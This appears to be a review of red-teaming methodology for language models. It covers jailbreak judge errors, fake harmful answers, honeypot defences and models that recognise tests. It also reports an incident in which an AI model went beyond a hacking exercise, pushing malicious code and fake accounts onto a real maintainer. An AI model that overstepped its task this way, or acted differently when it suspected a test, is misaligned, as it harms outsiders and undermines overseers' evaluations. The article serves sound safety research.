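OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every main model since GPT-5.2, and those models became steadily harder to attack. GPT-Red still found attacks that worked on all of them up to GPT-5.5, which suggests that it might also find attacks on GPT-5.6 if it were trained against that model. The fall to below 4% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red better than its predecessors did. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker trained against it, or one that another team built without GPT-Red.

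## Human checks: how often a reported success is real

An attacker that revises its attacks until a judge marks one as successful will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. People have to read the responses to learn how many reported successes are real. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results varied widely depending on which responses they read and what they counted as harmful.

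### Reading 6,642 apparent successes

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 *HarmBench* requests. One attack repeated the plain request. The others were GCG, PAIR, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variants of a request with randomly changed characters.

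The StrongREJECT judge screened all the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. They rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the researchers rechecked 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the hired labellers' verdicts.

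People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 apparent successes (22%) as harmful, so the rest were false. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but the counts are clear.) The share depends on the mix of attacks and targets the researchers chose to label, so it isn't a general estimate of StrongREJECT's reliability.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: the *HarmBench* classifier, JailJudge, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half of those for each combination of attack and target were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing, at 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

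Judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. The *HarmBench* classifier was correct as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, which were among the hardest of Llama's responses to judge. It was correct up to 58% of the time on Gemma 3 27B's answers to plain requests. A tester therefore can't use a judge's error rate on one target to correct the results on another.

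Changing the score at which a response counts as harmful didn't fix the judges' errors. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48–64% of the time, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would separate them well. Letting several judges vote didn't work either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When three judges had all misjudged a response, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

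### What the coin flip describes

The title is too strong if it refers to judges' accuracy on all responses. Most failed attacks end in a refusal that almost any judge can recognise, but the screening removed nearly all of these refusals. One judge had already misclassified every harmless response that remained, so other judges were likely to misclassify them too.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 responses, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. If it labels 99% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones correctly, its overall accuracy is about 95%, even though its accuracy on the hard ones is close to chance.

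Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same *HarmBench* classifier on 596 responses that no judge had screened. The classifier agreed with the majority of three human labellers 90% of the time. This figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, because Mazeika and colleagues assembled those responses to validate it, but the gap between 90% and 45–58% is still large enough to matter.

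Still, the hard responses matter most for an ASR, because every success StrongREJECT reports is a response it flagged.

Judges can also miss harmful responses. Gao tried three small chat models as judges, and they found only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the *HarmBench* classifier's. These chat models would therefore rate a target that apologises before complying as much safer than it is.

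The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of more advanced models. Red-teamers labelled 600 attempts by hand, 400 of them on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automated evaluator rarely reported a false success, but it missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The labellers weren't experts in these subjects, so they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it would work.

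Judging is easier when success leaves a visible trace, such as a deleted file. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports human checks of two judges that scored attacks on AI agents. People inspected equal numbers of reported successes and failures, and agreed with one judge 94% of the time and with the other 98%. All the disagreements were over reported successes, so about 12% and 4% of the reported successes they checked were false, compared with 78% in Schwinn and colleagues' sample.

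### How Best-of-N collects false positives

A judge's rare mistakes add up over repeated tries, and Best-of-N allows up to 10,000 tries per request. If a judge wrongly flags one failed response in 10,000 as successful, and its mistakes are independent, then over 10,000 tries it would report a success for 63% of the requests that a target never fulfils. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise testers who use a judge to select responses to check how well it selects them, as well as how well it rates single responses.

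A willing target usually complies before the judge can make many mistakes, but an attack on a resisting target continues until the target gives in or the judge wrongly reports a success.

Schwinn and colleagues corrected each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of reported successes that are real. On one model, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it. As a hypothetical example, an attack with a reported ASR of 90% and a precision of 20% would have a corrected ASR of 18%, lower than the 30% for an attack with a reported ASR of 50% and a precision of 60%.

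The correction ignores real successes that the judge missed. It also assumes that each reported success rests on a single flagged response. If the judge flags N responses to the same request and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is really harmful is:

1 − (1 − precision)^N

At a precision of 22%, the chance of at least one real success is 22% with one flagged response, 71% with five and 92% with ten. The true chances for five and ten are probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one response to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar ones. Schwinn and colleagues sensibly recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

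*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, suggests that stopping early distorts results more than repeated sampling itself does. Two people checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, including some where it had flagged only one of many tries. Correcting for StrongREJECT's mistakes lowered the ASR considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single try. The correction often lowered the ASR less for repeated sampling than for a single try, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses.

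A real Best-of-N success may also be hard to repeat. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack, reports that successful text prompts produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again. The paper attributes this to randomness in the target. False positives could also contribute, since the judge is unlikely to repeat a chance error when the prompt is sent again.

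A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge about each response several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If a judge has a 30% chance of flagging a borderline response, the chance that it does so all five times is about 0.2%. The same rule would also reject about 41% of the harmful responses that the judge flags 90% of the time, and it doesn't catch mistakes that the judge makes every time.

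Schwinn and colleagues offer two datasets as a more lasting remedy. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. JudgeStressTest is for people building better judges and contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

JudgeStressTest is useful for its purpose, but ReliableBench changes what a red-teaming test measures. It may leave out harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, and a target could be much weaker on those. The reported 70% accuracy may also be too high, because the researchers used the same kind of accuracy score to choose the requests.

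### Judging targets that resist

None of the four targets had adversarial training or a similar defence. Schwinn and colleagues expect judges to do worse on targets with such defences, particularly Circuit Breakers. This defence disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful output, so a successful attack may produce incoherent text instead of a refusal or a usable answer.

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, provide some evidence for this. They attacked Llama 3 8B with and without Circuit Breakers by adding optimised numbers directly to the model's representation of the prompt, and had five judges score the results:

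| Judge | ASR without a defence | ASR with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 78.0% | 48.8% |
| JailJudge | 76.0% | 48.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, told to count only usable help | 36.0% | 12.2% |

A developer using WildGuard would conclude that the defence did nothing, while one using StrongREJECT would think it had prevented more than two-thirds of the successes. Some of the disagreement comes from different criteria, since a judge that counts only usable help as a success should report fewer of them. But the choice of judge mattered more once the target resisted, as the *HarmBench* classifier's ASR was about twice the strictest judge's on the undefended model and four times as high on the defended one.

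### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Their 22% therefore measures how often the target cooperated, not how often an attacker got something useful. The two can differ because some models answer harmful requests with convincing nonsense.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues studied this behaviour by giving more than 80 models a forced choice. They told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, so it had to give up one by faking an answer, refusing, or really complying. They gave examples of each option and required the model to reason about the choice before answering.

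Many leading models chose to fake the answer, but closely related models behaved differently. Grok 3 rarely did so, while Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 often did. More capable models weren't clearly more likely to fake an answer (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could be chance), but their fake answers were more convincing. Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice wasn't explained by the type of training, the use of reasoning or a general tendency to lie.

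This experiment shows what models prefer when someone suggests faking an answer, but not how often they would come up with the idea on their own during an ordinary red-teaming test.

To test judges, the researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight judges, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and StrongREJECT. The judges counted answers as successful attacks more often when more capable models wrote them. Llama Guard seemed to do best, but only because it also missed a lot of real harm.

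A probe, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activity, did much better. The researchers trained it on activity recorded while models followed instructions to state facts honestly or dishonestly. On three open models with about 32 billion parameters, it flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary harmless ones.

Those two groups differ in subject as well as honesty, so the researchers also tested the probe on maths problems reworded to sound harmful, like those in Nikolić and colleagues' study, where they could check whether an answer was wrong. The probe was fairly accurate on large models but failed on small ones. When the researchers used it to push the models' internal activity towards dishonesty, the share of deliberately wrong maths answers rose from about 52% to 96%. Pushing the other way cut the share to 5%. This is good evidence that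 the probe detects something that causes the false answers. However, the probe requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

### Checking the facts

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested whether newer judging methods can spot these answers from the text alone. They took 154 responses by models that had chosen to fake an answer in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment. They scored them with five existing methods and their own, SEAV, all using Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model:

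| Method | Fake answers counted as successes |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES (scores the answer part by part) with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| Chat-model judge | 57.8% |
| Chat-model judge with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

SEAV splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence about each one, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and rates whether someone could follow them. It costs about $200 per 1,000 responses. Giving an ordinary judge web search hardly helped.

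Nobody checked whether all 154 answers were wrong. A model can deliberately fake an answer and still include correct instructions, so some of the 42% may be real successes. SEAV's results also depend heavily on the underlying model. With GLM-5 and a different search tool, it counted 18.2% of the same answers as successes, which seems inconsistent with Wu and colleagues' description of its results as stable.

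They also applied SEAV to multi-step answers that existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of 77 from JailbreakQR. These rejections are disagreements with the original labels, not proven errors, but they suggest that a large share of the successes in some benchmarks would be little help to an attacker.

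SEAV can't distinguish deliberate errors from other errors, and wrong answers are often not deliberate. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests pretended to help whether or not they could. Willing targets can therefore produce false compliance too. Another 50 training steps that rewarded the models for admitting they couldn't complete a request substantially reduced the pretence without making them much less willing to comply.

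Safety training can have a similar side effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models whose training penalised internal signs of harmfulness but never showed them how to refuse. These models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and instead changed the subject, gave empty instructions or produced broken text. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

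### A failure or a defence?

As a last line of defence, Simko and colleagues had an uncensored model write useless answers that would look harmful to weak judges. They call these answers honeypots, after the decoy systems that security teams set up for hackers. In one example, from Pandey and colleagues' slides about the study, a guide to writing hate mail tells the reader to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges called it harmful, but a human didn't.

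Across the whole set, those four judges flagged 84–95% of the honeypots and 92–96% of the genuinely harmful answers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which had instructions to look for honeypots, flagged 36% of the honeypots and 78% of the harmful answers. People rated the honeypots 1.50 out of 4 for usefulness to an attacker, and the harmful answers 3.38. The honeypots were written to fool judges, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch, but the honeypot about invisible stamps should have been easy to catch too.

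The researchers then trained models to avoid both kinds of answer, but to prefer a honeypot if the defence failed. They tested Qwen3 8B with Circuit Breakers against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Adding honeypots reduced the ASR from 65.4% to 53.2% as measured by the *HarmBench* classifier, but from 44.4% to 8.3% as measured by the judge that counted only usable help. Human ratings of usefulness fell from 1.95 to 0.84. A red team that relied on the *HarmBench* classifier would have missed most of the improvement. The method isn't reliable yet, since adding honeypots to Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers raised the rate of usable successes from 12.7% to 20.0%.

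Fake answers can also mislead an automated attack. When Panfilov and colleagues instructed Qwen3 32B to give fake answers, a version of GCG settled on strings that produced responses the *HarmBench* classifier counted as harmful. According to the probe, 96% of those responses were fake. The attack had stopped searching for real successes because the classifier had already counted the fake ones as successes.

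Fake answers can also fool the developer's own red team, which is the strongest reason not to rely on this defence. If testers can't distinguish a fake answer from a real one, they can't tell whether the model would actually help an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a habit of lying could spread to other subjects. A chemistry teacher whose innocent question looked suspicious might get a dangerous wrong answer with no warning, whereas a refusal would at least be clear. An attacker who knows the subject, or who asks several times and compares the answers, may detect the lie anyway.

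A fake answer counts as a successful attack if the tester wants to know whether the model refuses, but not if the tester wants to know what attackers could obtain. The same applies to attempts that fail because the model lacks the ability. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those for biological or chemical weapons, any answer other than a refusal should count as a failure of the model, however wrong it is. Testers who record compliance and usefulness separately can answer both questions from the same responses.

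## Tests that the target recognises as tests

A red-teaming result is a good guide to ordinary use only if the target behaves the same way in both settings. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If recognising a test makes the target more or less cooperative, it might refuse testers but comply with real users, or the reverse.

When a model notes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, there are three ways to read the remark:

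| Reading | What it means for the test | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better because someone is watching | The test understates the risk | Suppressing recognition makes harmful behaviour more common |
| The model complies more because it thinks the harm is fictional | The test overstates the risk | Evidence that the harm is real makes it less common |
| The model remarks on the test but acts as usual | The result stands | Neither change has an effect |

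### How testers measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a target recognises a test is to have a judge model search its reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared their judge with blind hand labels on 40 responses and found 90% agreement.

The measured rate of test recognition depends on whether the judge reads the model's full reasoning or only a summary, which is often all that companies show outsiders. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of recognition in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

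Testers can also ask the target what the exercise was for. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted both unprompted mentions of testing and answers to this question. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 2% of runs while working. When asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The higher figure may include recognition that the model never wrote down, but the question could also have suggested the idea.

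A third method reads the model's internal activity. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, built a probe for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They gave the model the same questions with two kinds of answer, one suited to testing and one to real use, and recorded how its activity differed. On new examples, the probe scored a random testing text above a random real-use text 81% of the time. Such a probe can detect recognition the model doesn't express, which matters because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written remarks about being tested in most of the open models it surveyed. But the probe might also react to text that merely discusses testing.

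### Does mentioning a test change the answer?

Announcing a test makes models refuse more. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added a cue about a safety evaluation to requests in English and five Indian languages. Across four models, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9, so general caution explains only part of the increase. However, an announcement is a much stronger hint than most red-teaming gives, and it could also act as a warning to be careful.

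Zhuang and Aranguri studied remarks that a model made without any such announcement. They took the 55 requests that drew the most remarks about testing from FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests worded like jailbreaks, and collected 500 responses to each from the open model Qwen3-32B. They then sorted the remarks by what the model thought the user was testing:

| Remark in the reasoning | Refusal rate |
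|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |
| Both | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 77.2% |

When a model thinks it is being tested, the obvious way to pass a safety test is to refuse, while in an ability test following the instructions looks like the right answer. A single figure for how often a model recognises tests doesn't separate these cases, so it can't be used to predict how far the model's measured refusal rate is from its true one.

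Some of the difference comes from the requests themselves, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and prompt a refusal. When every request counts equally, the gap between cases with safety remarks and cases with no remark shrinks from 45 points to 35.

To test whether the remarks themselves mattered, Zhuang and Aranguri took responses that contained no remark about testing, replaced a sentence of the reasoning with one, and let the model continue 50 times. Ten of 11 remarks shifted compliance in the direction they had predicted. The largest difference they highlight, between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, was 21.9 points. But the paper's discussion links safety remarks to more refusals, while its results section says they increased compliance. The most likely explanation is that the results section labels refusal rates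 as compliance rates, but the experiment is weaker evidence until someone corrects the paper.

Other studies of open models disagree about whether remarks have any effect, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out. Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more FORTRESS requests. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks into the reasoning of eight models, including Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, and found very little change. Most of the effect they found on safety came from Qwen.

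The choice of requests may explain much of this disagreement. FORTRESS requests often get harmful answers, so a remark can turn many of those answers into refusals. Knecht and colleagues used no jailbreaks, and their models rarely gave harmful answers, so the rate of such answers had little room to fall.

The remark may also come too late to matter. Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen's reasoning just before a remark about being tested and had the model continue from there, and 66% of the continuations contained the same kind of remark. Whatever led the model to suspect a test was already in the request or the earlier reasoning.

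### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering a model's internal activity can in principle change what the model recognises as well as what it writes. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried steering a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. This model added type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when it recognised a test. To build the steering pattern, the researchers took the model as it was before that training and compared its activity under instructions describing a test with its activity under instructions describing real use. With the pattern applied, the trained model wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

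Type hints are harmless, and the researchers had instilled the habit themselves. Anthropic's tests of its own models are more relevant. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing features connected with fake or suspicious content reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. A LessWrong discussion started by Ivanov quotes a later Anthropic report, apparently on Claude Opus 4.6, in which one steering pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while other patterns, including random ones, had much less effect.

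Both results suggest that the models behave better when they recognise a test. But Feng and colleagues point out that a steering pattern may also act directly on refusal, so a model could refuse less after steering even if recognising a test had never influenced its behaviour.

They looked for the overlap in individual neurons, the smallest units of the model's activity. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed 5,000 of them at their average activity in the sentences that don't mention a test. Across several models and sets of requests, the share of responses that mentioned testing fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

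QwQ-32B also refused less after the edit, even in responses that contained no remark about testing. The remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. One of the neurons promotes words such as "test", but another promotes "refuse" and "avoid". When Feng and colleagues repeated the edit without changing the model's internal signal for refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back and the remarks stayed rare. An ordinary steering experiment on this model would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of recognising the test.

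Unspoken recognition might explain some of the remaining drop. With 30,000 neurons edited, the probe's score for recognition fell by 1.98 before the model had written anything. But editing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of that fall could come from editing that many neurons, regardless of which ones.

A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning the test in its text. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams also trained models to use type hints more in tests. They then resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no remarks about testing. That model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller model did so 65.3 points more often. Knecht and colleagues' null result therefore applies to written remarks and does not establish how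 unspoken recognition affects behaviour.

### When the victim seems fictional

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

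Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident with no internet connection. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated. They added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from there, while another model simulated the responses of websites and tools.

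After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when they asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked or prepared to attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A prohibition stopped most of the attacks, but evidence that the victim was real stopped none. This counts heavily against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the harm was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model concludes that a person is simulated because that lets it finish the task. The model's most common argument was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion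 that the maintainer was simulated.

The replay was a simulation, and the model may have noticed. Its answers to direct questions also don't show what it was assuming while it worked. Still, five other models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

A model can have better reason to think its situation isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems. Models can also make this error outside tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal use. They therefore advise testers to take harmful behaviour seriously even if the model called the situation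 simulated.

### Newer models suspect a test more often

AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders in a similar way:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Outside the task or harmful |
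| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Some rates in this table may be too high and others too low. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% could overstate what it would do on the real internet. Either way, its attacks were outside the task it had been given. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 suspected an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their low rates could understate what they would do in real use. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it mostly cited practical obstacles and might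 attack if the attack were easier.

Better training could also explain why the newer Claude models attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of training from that of suspecting a test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. The newer models were more suspicious and attacked less, but that correlation doesn't show whether suspicion reduced the attacks. Suppressing the suspicion in one of these models and rerunning the exercises would be more informative, provided that the edit didn't also change the model's tendency to refuse.

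Test recognition may keep increasing without anyone intending it. Feng and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 made remarks about testing much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it. But a tester who wanted to compare runs with and without suspicion would find suspicion absent from only 4% of the runs.

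Anthropic's own measure bears more directly on whether recognising a test changes the target's behaviour. A model with access to the target's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of recognition from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge connected recognition to a specific choice the target made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

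If the judge is right, recognising the test affected the model's choices in many of these cases. But Anthropic says little about whether the choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without knowing the direction of the change, a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2's test results make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

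## Methods that make red-team findings more reliable

Testers can prevent many errors by planning the whole study before running the first attack. Most precautions take computing time or human labour, and which ones are worthwhile depends on the claim the tester wants to make.

### Start with the claim

The easiest claim to support is that a model can produce a harmful response, because one confirmed example is enough. A comparison, such as "model B is safer than model A", also requires testing both models with the same success criteria, kinds of request and number of tries, and with enough requests to rule out chance. An estimate of robustness requires all of this and a good reason to believe that the attacks were as strong as those the target will face. Otherwise, a low attack success rate could be due to weak attacks rather than a robust target.

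When a test set is small, chance alone can make two targets look different. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that common safety test sets contain only 100–500 harmful requests, and that some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two targets are each tested on a separate set of 150 requests, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between them could easily be due to chance. Halving that margin takes four times as many requests, though testing both targets on the same requests usually narrows it too.

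Larger tests take a lot of computation. At its default settings, GCG runs the target's network about 256,000 times for each request. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small test can reveal a large effect, and they suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed set for trying out ideas. Researchers would still need the full set for their main claims.

### Choose targets with different levels of resistance

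A cooperative target model can make weak attacks look strong, and a very resistant one may give the tester nothing to learn from. Testing attacks on several models that range from cooperative to resistant reduces both problems.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used nine versions of Llama 3 8B that could serve as such a panel. One complies with any request, one is Meta's ordinary release, and the others have various kinds of extra safety training, including Circuit Breakers. The same research team trained two of them, one simply to refuse harmful requests and the other to keep refusing while an attacker disturbed its internal activity. Comparing these two reveals more about adversarial training than comparing models from different companies.

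Testers should measure how cooperative or resistant each target on the panel is, since a developer's description may be wrong. They can use plain harmful requests to measure baseline compliance and a standard attack to get a first measure of resistance. Harmless tasks show whether a target is failing because it lacks the ability.

The tester also needs harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. Otherwise, a target that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. Beyer and colleagues found that few studies of defences fully account for needless refusals, even though checking for them takes only one response per request.

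Each extra target means more attacks to run. If all the targets share one base model, the tester can't tell whether the findings apply to other model families, so the panel should include at least one unrelated model.

### Develop attacks on some targets and test them on others

The tester can develop one set of attacks on a willing member of the panel and another on a resisting member, then run both sets on every target. The targets should include some that played no part in developing either set. Comparing the two sets shows how much the results depend on where the attacks came from, which made a large difference in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. To estimate robustness, the tester also has to adapt attacks to the final target.

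The requests need a similar split. Beyer and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model looks more robust if the test requests resemble its training data. They suggest something similar happened with R2D2, the model that resisted GCG but not TAP. GCG searches for an input that makes the target start its answer with a set phrase, such as "Sure, here". R2D2's training used that kind of attack, and its resistance carried over fairly well to other attacks that try to produce set phrases. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on such phrases.

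A red team may need only a few attacks if they are of different kinds. When Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success. Another variant of an attack already in the set would probably add little information.

### Run a matched baseline

Each attack needs a comparison with plain requests that get the same number of tries. In *REDPHYS*, for example, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) asked 13 models questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next, and altered the input to cause mistakes. One attack, PhysPatch, had an average success rate of 33.0%. But the models also got 32.9% of the unaltered questions wrong, and the two figures were within three percentage points of each other for every model. The success rate apparently includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, in which case PhysPatch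 caused almost no additional mistakes.

Lou and colleagues also included a deliberately crude attack, which blends two images without optimisation. Its average success rate was 44.8%, higher than that of three of the purpose-built attacks. Running a crude attack like this takes little effort and can reveal that a sophisticated one isn't worth the effort it requires.

The software settings have to match too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly varying the conversation format, the characters the attack could use and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt (the standing instructions). Two careful teams could therefore report quite different results for the same attack on the same model.

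### Correct for the judge's mistakes

If a tester knows how often a judge makes mistakes, they can estimate the true success rate α by rearranging the formula for the expected ASR:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting the false-positive rate removes the score a perfectly safe target would get. Dividing by TPR − FPR rescales the result so that a target that always complied would score 1.

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two equally safe systems had ASRs of 0.46 and 0.60. The correction recovers the true rate for both:

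| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) | 0.50 |

This correction works only if the tester measures the error rates separately for each target. If the tester instead used the average rates for the two systems (0.83 and 0.23), the corrected figures would be 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap between the systems would grow from 14 percentage points to about 23.

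*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of harmful responses a judge missed could rise by up to 0.24 when only the style of the responses changed. Suppose a tester measures a judge's true positive rate as 0.90 and its false positive rate as 0.05 on one target, but the next target's style lowers the true positive rate to 0.66. If attacks on the second target succeed half the time, correcting the judge's results with the first target's error rates would give an estimated success rate of only 0.36.

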